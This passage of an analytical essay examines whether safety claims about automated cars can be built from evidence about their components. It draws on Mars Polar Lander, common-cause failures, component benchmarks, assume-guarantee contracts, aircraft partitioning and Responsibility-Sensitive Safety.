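By this definition, a car's safety is emergent almost automatically. Rushby cites the observation that "collision" has no meaning for the brakes, steering or accelerator taken separately. But a new concept doesn't necessarily make a property hard to derive from the parts. Temperature is a new concept compared with the velocities of atoms, and physicists routinely calculate it from them. A car's total braking delay involves no new concept, yet a company can get it wrong if each team checks only its own part.

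Rushby concludes that system failures of this sort are probably just unexpected rather than emergent. Traffic jams, for instance, look emergent until the model includes the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones have to brake. Rushby attributes such failures to ignorance about what the system must do, how its components can behave, or how they interact.

Rushby also shows how correct proofs about components can mislead. Suppose engineers prove that components A and B together have property P (A∥B ⊢ P), and that A and C together have property Q (A∥C ⊢ Q). All three together may not have P. For example, suppose A is a car's planner, B its brakes and C a video recorder, while P is stopping in time and Q is saving the footage. If the recorder sometimes takes up most of the processor it shares with the planner, the braking command arrives late. This can happen even though both proofs are correct,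 because the proof about braking did not include the recorder.

Rushby's diagnosis fits the modest claim and the claim about incomplete specifications. Those two claims are enough to show that we can't conclude a car is safe just because every component meets its specification. The word "emergent" adds little to them, and it can make an ordinary gap in knowledge sound mysterious.

### Mars Polar Lander

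NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. Leveson uses the loss as an example of an interaction accident. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, traces the loss to the descent engines shutting down too early. JPL's review board could not rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent, but the board had little doubt about this one.

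Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the movement could produce a false touchdown signal. In tests, these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a touchdown flag after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always set the flag, and one between 10 and 20 milliseconds might.

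Nothing cleared the flag afterwards. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the false signals had ended about a minute earlier. It then acted on the flag and shut down the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at a little over 20.

According to JPL, engineers later unfolded the legs of the next lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one false signal lasted long enough to set the flag.

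In Leveson's account, the legs and the software both performed as specified, which is true of the specification the programmers worked from. But JPL found a system-level requirement that the software must not use the touchdown data until the lander was close to the surface, and the software specification omitted it. Whether the software met its requirements therefore depends on which document you check. Even the system-level requirement did not mention false signals, so a programmer who saw it might have thought it acceptable to record the data early and act on it later.

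The software read the sensors that early to meet another requirement, which was meant to keep the load on the processor constant. Sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions, so this was a sensible precaution.

The case fits the claim about incomplete specifications well but does not support the ambitious one. JPL's explanation reduces the failure to a missing line of code that would have reset the flag, and engineers added that line for the next lander. Different people also had the necessary knowledge beforehand. A test on 16 June 1997 recorded the false signals. Two weeks later, programmers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors and did not discuss the false signals. In June 1998, a test of the legs with the flight software running might have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians corrected the wiring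 but did not unfold the legs again.

### The cars that would not leave the ferry

Leveson and Thomas also describe a car rental company in coastal Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as cars do on a ferry. It therefore disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them.

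Nobody was hurt, but a failed trip also counts as a loss. The handbook gives no date and cites no investigation, so the story illustrates what can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

As on the lander, the problem came from a rule for interpreting a measurement. The lander's software treated two positive readings as a landing, and the anti-theft device treated movement with the engine off as theft. Both rules worked in the situations their designers expected.

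The ferry case also shows that testing the whole car may not be enough. The rental company could have tested a complete car on every road in the state without finding the problem. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing a system's boundary around what its designers can control, which would leave the ferry outside, so the company would have had to think of ferries when listing the conditions its cars might meet.

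### A component with the wrong requirement

A sceptic can explain both losses without emergence, by arguing that in each case a component had the wrong requirement and correcting it would have prevented the loss. The lander's software needed a requirement to ignore touchdown signals above 40 metres, and the anti-theft device needed one to distinguish theft from a sea crossing. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which also investigated the lander, similarly described the problem as a missing software requirement to clear false signals before using the sensor data.

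Almost any accident can be redescribed this way. If some component could have prevented the accident by behaving differently, one can always write that behaviour down afterwards and call it the correct requirement. The objection is therefore hard to refute, but it does little to help engineers find the requirement beforehand.

It also leaves open which component should have had a different requirement. Suppose the engineers had made the lander's touchdown detection ignore any signal lasting up to 33 milliseconds. Such a signal can cover four readings taken 10 milliseconds apart, so the software would have needed five positive readings in a row. After a real touchdown, the fifth reading would come 40 to 50 milliseconds later, but the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds or the lander might tip over. This fix would have used nearly all of that time, whereas clearing the old flag would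 have caused no such delay. To choose between the two fixes, an engineer has to consider the legs, the sampling rate and the engines together.

Defenders of the systems view therefore reply that engineers can find the right requirement only by analysing the whole system. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it would be enough to test components more thoroughly against their specifications.

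However, "only" is too strong. JPL reports that the lander's flaw came to light when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, and the engines later shut down prematurely. Engineers can routinely test software with brief false signals, without a full analysis of the spacecraft, and JPL recommended doing so. Someone reviewing the anti-theft device alone could also have asked what else moves a parked car. Systems engineers had already written a requirement meant to prevent the lander's problem, and checking that every system requirement reached the software specification would have caught its omission.

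Once engineers have identified a safety requirement, they can often assign it to a single component and test it there. Evidence about components can therefore support a claim about the safety of the whole car, provided there is a separate argument that the requirements together rule out the hazards.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow defended a more pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He focused on systems with two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads rapidly to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add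 more parts that can interact. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are an expected result of how the system works, even if they are rare.

Perrow's argument goes further than the claim about incomplete specifications, because he doubted that more analysis could ever close the gap. Investigators can still fully explain a normal accident afterwards, so he is not claiming strong emergence. The accidents he describes start with failures, usually several small ones, whereas Leveson's interaction accidents can happen without any.

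Leveson shares some of Perrow's distrust of backup components, arguing that duplicating parts does little to prevent accidents that arise from software. But Leveson thinks engineers can learn to prevent such accidents. High-pressure steam engines exploded often in the early nineteenth century, and engineers did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after 1850. Leveson expects risk to rise when technology advances faster than engineering knowledge and to fall when the knowledge catches up.

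*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both Perrow's theory and a rival school, which studies organisations with very good operating records, for narrow definitions, unclear concepts and confusing reliability with safety.

Part of the disagreement between Leveson and Perrow disappears once we separate preventing a particular accident from preventing all accidents. Before Mars Polar Lander attempted to land, JPL had more than 50 senior experts look for ways the descent could fail, and according to JPL, their analysis included a premature touchdown signal. This supports Leveson, because the hazard could be found and took one line of code to fix. But the experts accepted the contractor's description of the software and its testing, and a premature signal probably caused the loss of the lander. JPL had lost another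 Mars spacecraft ten weeks earlier and was looking hard for such problems, which supports Perrow's doubts about how much organisations can foresee and act on.

Perrow's thesis is hard to test because it gives no accident rate. Neither one crash nor years without one would show whether it is right. For automated cars, the accident rate and the amount of slack both matter a great deal, and designers can partly control the slack. A car at 50 km/h reaches a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in just under three seconds. At 25 km/h it takes nearly six, which gives the software more time to correct a mistake nobody predicted.

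## The argument from safe components to a safe car, premise by premise

Engineers often handle a complicated machine by examining each component separately and then combining the results into a conclusion about the whole. For an automated car, a compositional argument of this kind needs six premises:

1. Each component meets its specification.
2. If every component meets its specification, the car behaves safely.
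3. Each component behaves in the car as it did in testing.
4. The engineers know how the components interact.
5. When components fail, their failures combine with known probabilities.
6. The surroundings stay within what the engineers assumed.

If all six premises are true, the car is acceptably safe. The second premise was false for Mars Polar Lander because the software specification left out a requirement.

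Some of these premises fail only in practice, meaning engineers could establish them with more or better work of the kind they already do. A premise fails in principle if no amount of evidence from examining components one at a time could establish it.

### Why engineers want the argument to work

A car maker buys brakes, radars and often software from other companies, and may not be able to inspect everything it buys. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a modular approach in which the car maker builds its safety argument on its suppliers' safety arguments. A supplier could then use the same evidence about a brake for several car models. After a software update, the car maker would have to redo only the part of the argument about the changed module.

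Arguing from safe components also appeals because nobody can test a whole car in every combination of conditions. Suppose ten conditions matter to a car, such as light, rain and traffic density, and each can take five values. That gives about 9.8 million combinations, and driving each for one minute would take more than 18 years. If the car has five modules and each is sensitive to only two of the conditions, 125 module tests cover every combination that affects each module. But this saving depends on the engineers being right about which conditions affect which module, and on no new behavior appearing when the modules work together.

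### When taking a system apart works

Leveson and Thomas use weight as an example of a property that engineers can safely break down. They can weigh the pieces of an object separately and add up the results. The handbook lists four conditions under which this approach works:

- Each component operates independently.
- A component behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
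- Engineers can examine interactions two components at a time and then combine the results.

Unlike weight, which meets all four conditions, the safety of an automated car meets none of them fully. For example, the planner depends on perception, and the car's movements change what its cameras see. Leveson and Thomas accept that the conditions were true, or nearly true, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build.

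The condition about feedback is stricter than it needs to be. When parts affect each other, engineers can't simply add up the results for each part. But they can still calculate how a cruise control will behave from equations for the engine, the car's mass and the controller, because those equations describe how each part responds to any input. Nobody has a comparable description of a neural network that detects pedestrians. Evidence about the network comes from a sample of inputs, and feedback can give it inputs outside that sample.

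None of the four conditions asks whether the specifications are right, so a system could satisfy them all and still be dangerous.

### Specifications that do not add up

Bench tests can show that a brake or a learned detector meets its specification. Engineers must then show that a car whose components all meet their specifications is safe, even with the misses that the detector's required success rate allows.

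Suppose a detector labels each object ten times a second, and the prediction module forecasts a path only after the label has stayed unchanged for five frames in a row, so that it does not act on a brief error. If the label stays the same from one frame to the next with probability p, independently of earlier frames, the module takes an average of (1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p)p⁵) frames to make a forecast.

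In the example from the first section, a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road could wait about two seconds before braking for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The last column below shows how often the label alone would take up those two seconds.

| Chance that the label persists | Average wait | Distance covered at 50 km/h | Chance of waiting more than 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 s | 10 m | 1% |
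| 0.8 | 1.0 s | 14 m | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.6 s | 23 m | 27% |
| 0.6 | 3.0 s | 41 m | 52% |

When persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the average delay triples, and the car goes from usually having enough time to usually having too little. Both modules could still meet their specifications if the detector's sets a minimum accuracy per frame, the predictor's sets a maximum error for the forecasts it makes, and neither limits the delay.

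Accuracy per frame does not even determine the delay. A detector that gives the wrong label in every fifth frame is 80% accurate, but its label never stays the same for the five frames the predictor needs, so the predictor would never produce a forecast. Another detector with the same accuracy might make all its errors in one two-second stretch of every ten seconds. With that detector, the predictor would usually produce a forecast within half a second, although sometimes for the wrong kind of object.

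Real systems use similar rules. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors in a simulated car whose planner received only objects tracked for four consecutive frames. Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label. Persistence also varies with conditions. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) measured detection in daylight, in rain and at night, and found that the average quality of detections and their variability both depend on distance, which a single average score does not show.

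This premise fails only in practice, because an engineer who reads the two specifications together can calculate the delay and add a requirement that limits it.

### Why a component can behave differently in the car

A flight simulator at the University of Graz has the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but they often break in the simulator. Leveson and Thomas explain that a real aircraft pitches slightly nose-down as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software does not reproduce this movement, so pilots press the pedals harder and for longer. Engineers would not find the problem by bench-testing the pedals unless they already knew how hard pilots would press.

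Driving software has a similar problem because of closed-loop feedback. In an open-loop test, engineers play a recording to the software and compare its output with the correct answer. The output doesn't affect the next frame, which is whatever the original car recorded. On the road, the software's output moves the car, which changes its distance from other objects, the viewing angle and what is hidden behind a parked van. The software then has to interpret a view that its own earlier output helped to produce.

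Suppose a car is 10 centimetres off its intended path and the software updates its steering ten times a second. If each update corrects a tenth of the deviation, about 1 centimetre remains after two seconds. If the slightly unusual view instead leads the software to increase the deviation by 10% at each update, the car is about 67 centimetres off after the same two seconds. After the first update, the two deviations differ by only 2 centimetres, which might seem negligible in an open-loop test.

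Other road users add to the feedback. A prediction affects what the car does, the car affects what nearby drivers do, and their reactions determine whether the prediction was right. If the software predicts that another driver will yield and the car moves forward, the driver may yield because the car moved. In a recording, that driver does the same thing whatever the software predicts. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this mismatch between recordings and driving the "dynamics gap".

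Training can take this feedback into account. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compared a prediction model trained only on recordings with one also trained to deal with the situations its own earlier outputs led to. The two did equally well at making a single forecast from a recording. When they forecast repeatedly as the scene developed, the second had up to 35% fewer collisions and left the road up to 67% less often.

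The premise that components behave in the car as they did in testing fails in principle for learned components tested on recordings, because a recording cannot contain what the camera would have seen if the car had braked a second earlier. Closed-loop simulation can supply those views, but the result then depends on the planner, the vehicle model and the simulated traffic, so it is no longer evidence about the component alone. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) similarly argues that recorded images can support a comparison of perception, but that a claim about closed-loop driving also needs evidence about how commands, motion and later observations affect one another. The premise can be true of a simpler component, such as a brake controller, if engineers can prove something about its response to every possible input.

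### How well component scores predict driving

The evidence on whether component scores reliably predict how cars drive is mixed, and almost all of it comes from simulation. If they did, the gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests would matter less.

Object detection scores predict collisions in simulation fairly well. Schreier and colleagues tested each of 16 detectors in the same simulated car on 36 busy routes. Average precision, the standard detection score, had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Giving more weight to nearby objects raised this to 0.955. Calculating the scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the driving tests.

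Some features of the study probably made the relationship look stronger than it would be for a manufacturer choosing between two good detectors. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each taken once halfway through training and once at the end, which widened the range of quality. Schreier and colleagues also calculated each detector's scores from logs of its own drives, so the scores reflected the views that the car's behaviour had produced, which scores from a fixed set of recordings would not. They also used the same planner with every detector, and they warn that other planners might give different results.

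*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports lower correlations with simulated collision rates, 0.70 for average precision and 0.81 for a broader score that also counts errors in position, size and speed. Adding a measure of dangerous errors raised the broader score's correlation to 0.925. This measure penalises a detector when its box does not fully cover the object as seen from the car, or when the box places the object's near side too far away. Standard scores treat placing a truck a metre too far away the same as placing it a metre too close, although the first error is more likely to cause a crash.

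*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a related criticism and adds that open-loop tests cannot show which errors the planner would later have compensated for.

The accuracy of software that predicts other road users' movements is a poor guide to how well the car will drive. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several predictors with two planners in 50 difficult traffic scenes. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user, while the other made contingency plans for several possible forecasts. The predictor that led to the best driving with the contingency planner ranked only fifth for accuracy. It was a reduced version of a larger model, with 86% fewer parameters.

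Bouzidi and colleagues also tested a perfect predictor, which read the other road users' future movements from the recording. The car caused a collision in one scene (2%) with the contingency planner and in six (12%) with the simpler planner, even though every forecast was correct. With so few collisions, small differences between predictors mean little. The other road users also followed their recorded paths and could not react to the car. Even so, the result shows that a perfect component can guarantee little when the next one uses its output poorly.

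The simpler planner also drove badly with predictors whose forecasts changed a lot from moment to moment. Prediction benchmarks usually evaluate one forecast per scene, so they do not measure these changes. Tran and colleagues tested ten predictors and found no strong relationship between driving performance and accuracy on recordings, but they did find a strong one when they measured accuracy while the predictor was running in the simulated car. The predictor's speed also mattered, because a more accurate forecast may arrive too late to be useful.

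Similar problems affect tests of planned paths. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for complete driving models. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the path a human drove did not correlate significantly with closed-loop performance. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven results it lists give about −0.14. A composite score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress correlated much more strongly with closed-loop performance, at 0.90 across eight models.

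SafeDrive had the best safety scores in the open-loop test but came fifth of the eight models in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because the closed-loop benchmark penalises slow driving, so the lower rank doesn't show that SafeDrive was more dangerous. Driving scores combine safety with progress, and a safety argument needs to separate them.

Component scores are useful for choosing what to develop further, and better components can improve the whole system. When Liao and colleagues trained an end-to-end driving model to focus more on the near side of objects, its collision rate fell by almost 30%. But even a correlation of 0.9 only helps to rank detectors, and doesn't show that a car with the best one is safe enough to carry passengers.

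### Interactions that nobody listed

A car with 20 components has 190 pairs to check and 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations will not matter, but engineers need a reason to leave them out. Checking pairs is not always enough, as the earlier example of a planner, brakes and a video recorder showed.

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) divides unexpected interactions into those that occur along a route nobody had considered and those that occur along a known route. Aircraft engineers control the first kind with partitioning. Software partitions stop one program from overwriting another's memory or taking its processor time, and network partitions stop a faulty device from flooding the shared network. Partitioning could have kept the video recorder from delaying the brakes. It cannot detect when a receiver misinterprets a message that arrives on time and through the right channel.

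Leveson and Thomas give an example from two specialists at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Bartley and Lingberg. An aircraft's flap controller sends other systems a "flaps extended" signal. This could mean that the flaps have left the retracted position, that they have reached the first extended position, or that the pilot has moved the lever. The flaps may take 5 to 10 seconds to reach the first extended position. If the hydraulics fail, the lever can move while the flaps stay where they are.

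Suppose engineers change the controller so that it takes the signal from the lever instead of the flaps. The signal's name and format stay the same, so the interface document needs no revision, but a system that relied on the old meaning may now act too early. Bartley and Lingberg point out that the flap engineers cannot judge the effects of the change without the people who designed the systems that use the signal.

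A car's software could have the same problem with a signal such as "object stationary" if an update raised the speed below which an object counts as stationary. Better documentation and reviews can catch such changes, so the premise that engineers know the interactions fails mainly in practice. However, engineers can rarely prove that they have listed every interaction. Partitioning helps because it gives them grounds to rule out whole classes of interaction without thinking of each one.

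### Failures that share a cause

Backup components make a car safer only if they do not fail at the same time as the components they back up. Suppose a car has two detection channels, one using cameras and one using lidar, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels, such as heavy spray or a wrong timestamp. Engineers call this common-cause failure. These shared causes alone make both channels miss 5 pedestrians in a million, 500 times as many as the independent calculation predicts. If each channel missed a tenth as many pedestrians but 5% of the remaining misses still had a shared cause, joint misses would become only about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the channels were independent.

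Misses can coincide even when no single fault links the channels. Suppose both channels work perfectly in 99% of encounters, but each misses one pedestrian in 100 in the other 1%, which occur on wet nights. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall. Even if their misses on wet nights are independent of each other, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters, which is 100 times the estimate from multiplying their overall miss rates.

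Testing each channel separately doesn't show how often both miss the same pedestrian. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the rate at which both miss could be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000. The channels' individual failure rates therefore cannot, even in principle, establish the premise that failures combine with known probabilities. Engineers have to test the channels together or explain why their misses should be unrelated. Testing them together can take a long time, because showing with 95% confidence that joint misses occur no more than once in 100 million encounters would require about 300 million representative encounters without one.

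Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft in which the same malfunction created a hazard and disabled the safeguard against it. The manufacturer of the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Fans and valves were supposed to remove the smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves' control system, so the valves could not operate.

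Rushby gives a more abstract example, in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. An automated search found ways the pair could still deliver a wrong answer. In one, the connection that distributes the input, which may be as simple as a solder joint, gives both processors the same wrong value. Both processors then work correctly and agree on a wrong result. Similarly, two pedestrian detectors that read the same dirty camera could wrongly agree that the road is clear.

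Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that software failures are not random events, so engineers cannot assign them probabilities in the usual way. This seems too strict. A program may always fail on the same input, but chance partly determines when a car meets that input, so a detector's miss rate still makes sense. The rate depends on the mix of situations, though, so a detector tested in Phoenix could have a very different rate in a rainy city.

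Doubts about a safety argument combine differently from component failures. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) considers how confidence in separate claims supports a conclusion that needs all of them. If ten claims are each held with 99% confidence, confidence in the conclusion is about 90% when the claims are independent and at least 90% when they are not. Correlation therefore hardly matters here, whereas it changed the result for the two detection channels by a factor of 500.

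The number of claims matters more. With 100 claims at 99% confidence each, the independent calculation gives 37%, and the calculation for correlated claims gives a lower bound of 0%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because neither accounts for why an argument has several claims. Two different kinds of evidence for the same claim, such as testing and code analysis, should increase confidence in it.

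### Surroundings that do not match the assumptions

The last premise is about the world, so no component test can establish it. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers slow the aircraft on the runway. To keep them from deploying in the air, the software allowed them to deploy only when switches on the wheels detected weight. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop faster. Instead, the aircraft accelerated and eventually hit a highway embankment.

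The software's rule would have been sound if every landing had put enough weight on the wheels. Engineers can gather evidence for an assumption like this from landing records or, for a car, from road data. They can also have the system check its assumptions while it operates, as an ADS does when it monitors for signs that it has left its operational design domain. Such checks work only for assumptions that someone has identified and that can be tested with the system's sensors.

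People near a driverless car also adapt to it. Pedestrians who learn that it always stops may start stepping out in front of it at shorter distances. Data collected before the car arrived would then underestimate how often it has to brake hard.

### Rushby's verdict, then and now

In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby concluded that guaranteeing critical properties by compositional methods was "generally infeasible at present". Reasoning from components usually works for properties that need to hold only most of the time, such as a laptop not freezing, but unexpected interactions too often make it fail for properties that must always hold, such as safety. Rushby gives this as the reason that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

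Regulators accept some risk from automated cars rather than requiring them to be safe all the time. An argument from safe components could support a claim about the accident rate even if it cannot guarantee safety. However, the acceptable rate of serious accidents is so low that rare interactions and shared failures can determine whether the car meets it.

Better specifications and records of interactions could solve some of these problems, and "at present" is accurate for those. It is too optimistic for learned components tested only on recordings and for backup channels tested only separately, because more tests of the same kind would not supply the missing information. Researchers have tried to repair parts of the argument with assume-guarantee contracts, which guarantee a certain output from each component as long as stated assumptions hold.

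In a more recent paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) still put the whole system first, arguing that engineers should assess the deployed system in its setting rather than try to show that the AI model inside it is trustworthy. They count self-driving cars among the systems that still contain plenty of conventional engineering. In such systems, they would treat each learned component as an untrusted black box and have a separate guard check its output while the system runs. They also warn that a system can fail because of its overall complexity and coupling, as well as because of faults in its components.

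A guard reduces how much engineers have to prove about a neural network. They may be able to verify a simple guard completely, such as a program that keeps the car below a set speed near a crossing. But a guard that checks whether the network has missed a pedestrian has to detect pedestrians itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge is difficult without AI. The car's safety then depends partly on how often the guard and the network miss the same person.

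## How far contracts between components repair the argument

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption A, about a component's inputs and surroundings, with a guarantee G, about its output. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) counts a run of the system as satisfying the contract if A ⇒ G is true of that run. A run that violates the assumption therefore satisfies the contract whatever the component does. If a pedestrian detector's contract assumes daylight, the detector does not breach it by missing someone at night.

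Contracts can repair much of the argument from safe components because they turn interactions into statements that engineers can compare before they build the car.

### Combining two contracts

Suppose perception's contract guarantees G₁ under assumption A₁, and the planner's contract guarantees G₂ under assumption A₂. If A₁ and G₁ together imply A₂, the pair guarantees G₂ under A₁. Anything the planner assumes that perception cannot guarantee, such as a dry road, becomes an extra assumption of the pair. Engineers can replace a component without redoing the rest of the argument, as long as the new one assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less.

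The rule needs more care when two components rely on each other. Rushby describes one component that guarantees p assuming q, and another that guarantees q assuming p. Engineers may conclude that the pair delivers both p and q under certain technical conditions, but otherwise the reasoning can be circular. For example, a planner might slow down for an object once perception has confirmed it, while perception confirms an object once the car has slowed enough for a steady image. If the car drives on at full speed and perception never confirms the object, both contracts hold, because neither assumption came true.

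When two components' guarantees depend on each other, the usual solution is to reason one time step at a time. Each component must produce correct output at the next step if the other's output has been correct so far. If both start correctly, neither can be the first to go wrong, so both guarantees hold throughout. This reasoning can show that something bad never happens, but not that perception will ever confirm an object. If perception can confirm the object only after the planner slows down, and the planner slows down only for confirmed objects, an engineer would have to break the circle, for example by making the planner slow down for unconfirmed objects too.

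### A contract for perception and braking

For a pedestrian standing in the car's lane, the perception module's contract might assume that she is in plain view and well lit. It might guarantee that the module finds her in an image taken when she is at least D metres away, with a position error of at most e metres. The planner's contract assumes this and guarantees that the car stops at least m metres short of her.

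The two contracts fit together only if D is large enough. A car at speed v covers vτ metres during the total delay τ between the image and the braking, then v²/(2b) metres while it brakes at a deceleration of b. She may also be e metres closer than perception reports. It is therefore enough that

D = vτ + v²/(2b) + e + m.

The table gives D for a position error of 1 metre and a final gap of 2 metres.

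| Speed | Dry road (8 m/s²), 0.5 s delay | Wet road (5 m/s²), 0.5 s delay | Wet road (5 m/s²), 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 14 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 22 m | 29 m | 43 m |
| 70 km/h | 36 m | 51 m | 70 m |

A perception module that guarantees detection at 30 metres is therefore good enough for 50 km/h on a wet road, provided the total delay stays within half a second. If a software update makes perception 0.2 seconds slower, the car needs 32 metres to stop and the contracts are no longer compatible. Engineers would find this by calculation, without a road test.

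The same exercise might have helped Uber before the Tempe crash. Within its braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so the planner's contract would have had to assume a correct predicted path at that distance or more. Someone would then have had to ask whether the prediction software could guarantee this while an object's label kept changing, but only someone who had already thought of changing labels would have asked.

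### Partitioning in aircraft

Contracts describe what components pass to each other on purpose, while partitioning keeps programs that share a computer or network from interfering with each other. Older airliners needed partitioning less because each function, such as the autopilot, had its own computers. Newer airliners run many functions on shared hardware, so the operating system gives each program its own slots of processor time, and guard devices on the network stop components from transmitting out of turn.

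Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, calls the result composability, meaning that a property engineers have established for one component still holds after integration, even when other components are faulty. Car makers have lacked such guarantees, and Rushby says that combining an engine and a transmission developed separately could take six months because of unanticipated interactions and details such as the timing of messages.

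Partitioning therefore makes part of the argument from safe components hold by design, as long as engineers configure the partitions correctly. This is a large job. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) reports that the configuration for an airliner could run to 50,000 lines.

The same paper explains why partitioning is not enough to certify components separately. A jet engine must not deliver more than idle thrust while the doors of its thrust reverser are unlatched, or the thrust could blow them off. The engine's controller therefore needs a signal from the reverser's controller. Nobody could discover this by studying only the two controllers' software, because the interaction is physical, between the thrust and the doors.

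A car's steering and brakes interact through the tyres in a similar way. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that any grip a car uses for turning is unavailable for stopping. If a wet road allows 5 m/s² in total and the car is swerving at 3 m/s², only 4 m/s² remains for braking. At 50 km/h that adds nearly 5 metres to the stopping distance, so a detection distance of 30 metres is no longer enough. A contract that limits the steering and braking commands jointly could prevent this, whereas perfectly isolating the two computers would not.

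Faults increase the number of cases to analyse, because a partly failed component may still provide a weaker guarantee. Five components with three levels of performance each have 243 combinations. Rushby suggests ranking the levels and requiring each component to perform at level i or better whenever its own faults and the guarantees it receives are no worse than level i. For example, if dirt on a camera cuts the guaranteed detection distance to 20 metres, the planner could limit the vehicle's speed to about 39 km/h on a wet road.

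### Safety cases in modules

Engineers can apply the same idea to the safety case. In a modular safety case, each component has its own argument, evidence and list of assumptions, and a separate contract records which claim in one module supports which assumption in another. Hansson's *Towards Composable Safety* describes SafeCer, a European project with more than 30 partners that ran from 2011 to 2015 and tried to make such arguments reusable in cars, aircraft, trains and other products. The plan was to reason about components in relative isolation before addressing their interfaces and emergent behaviour. This makes the difficult work on interfaces and emergent behaviour smaller and easier to locate, but engineers still have to do it.

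The modules of the argument may also not match the modules of the car. Whether a car can stop for someone who steps out from behind a parked van depends on how the perception system reports hidden areas, what speed the planner chooses and how well the brakes work. No single supplier can therefore claim that the car can stop in time.

ISO 26262, the standard on electronic malfunctions, has a procedure for a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops before knowing which car will use it. The supplier assumes safety requirements and conditions of use, develops the part to meet them, and documents the assumptions. The company that builds the part into a car must then check that the assumptions hold for that car. If they do not, someone has to change the part or the car, or show that the difference does no harm.

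A brake unit may be designed to stop a car of up to 2,000 kg at 8 m/s². A robotaxi with its sensors, computers and passengers might weigh 2,600 kg. If the unit can exert no more force, the deceleration falls to about 6.2 m/s² and the braking distance from 50 km/h grows from 12 to nearly 16 metres. The integrator will catch this if the supplier wrote down the weight limit. But the contract will not include assumptions that the supplier made without noticing, such as that a human driver would never command full braking 20 times in an hour.

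### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car also interacts with vehicles whose makers and drivers have never seen its contracts. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed rules for these interactions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They accepted that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident, since other cars can surround it and hit it, so they aimed for a car that never causes one. They also wanted the rules to compose, so that there would be no accidents if every road user followed them.

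The best-known rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front. In the version that Koopman and colleagues give, with simpler symbols, it is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and u that of the leading car. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the follower accelerates at a for its whole reaction time ρ and only then brakes, at b or more.

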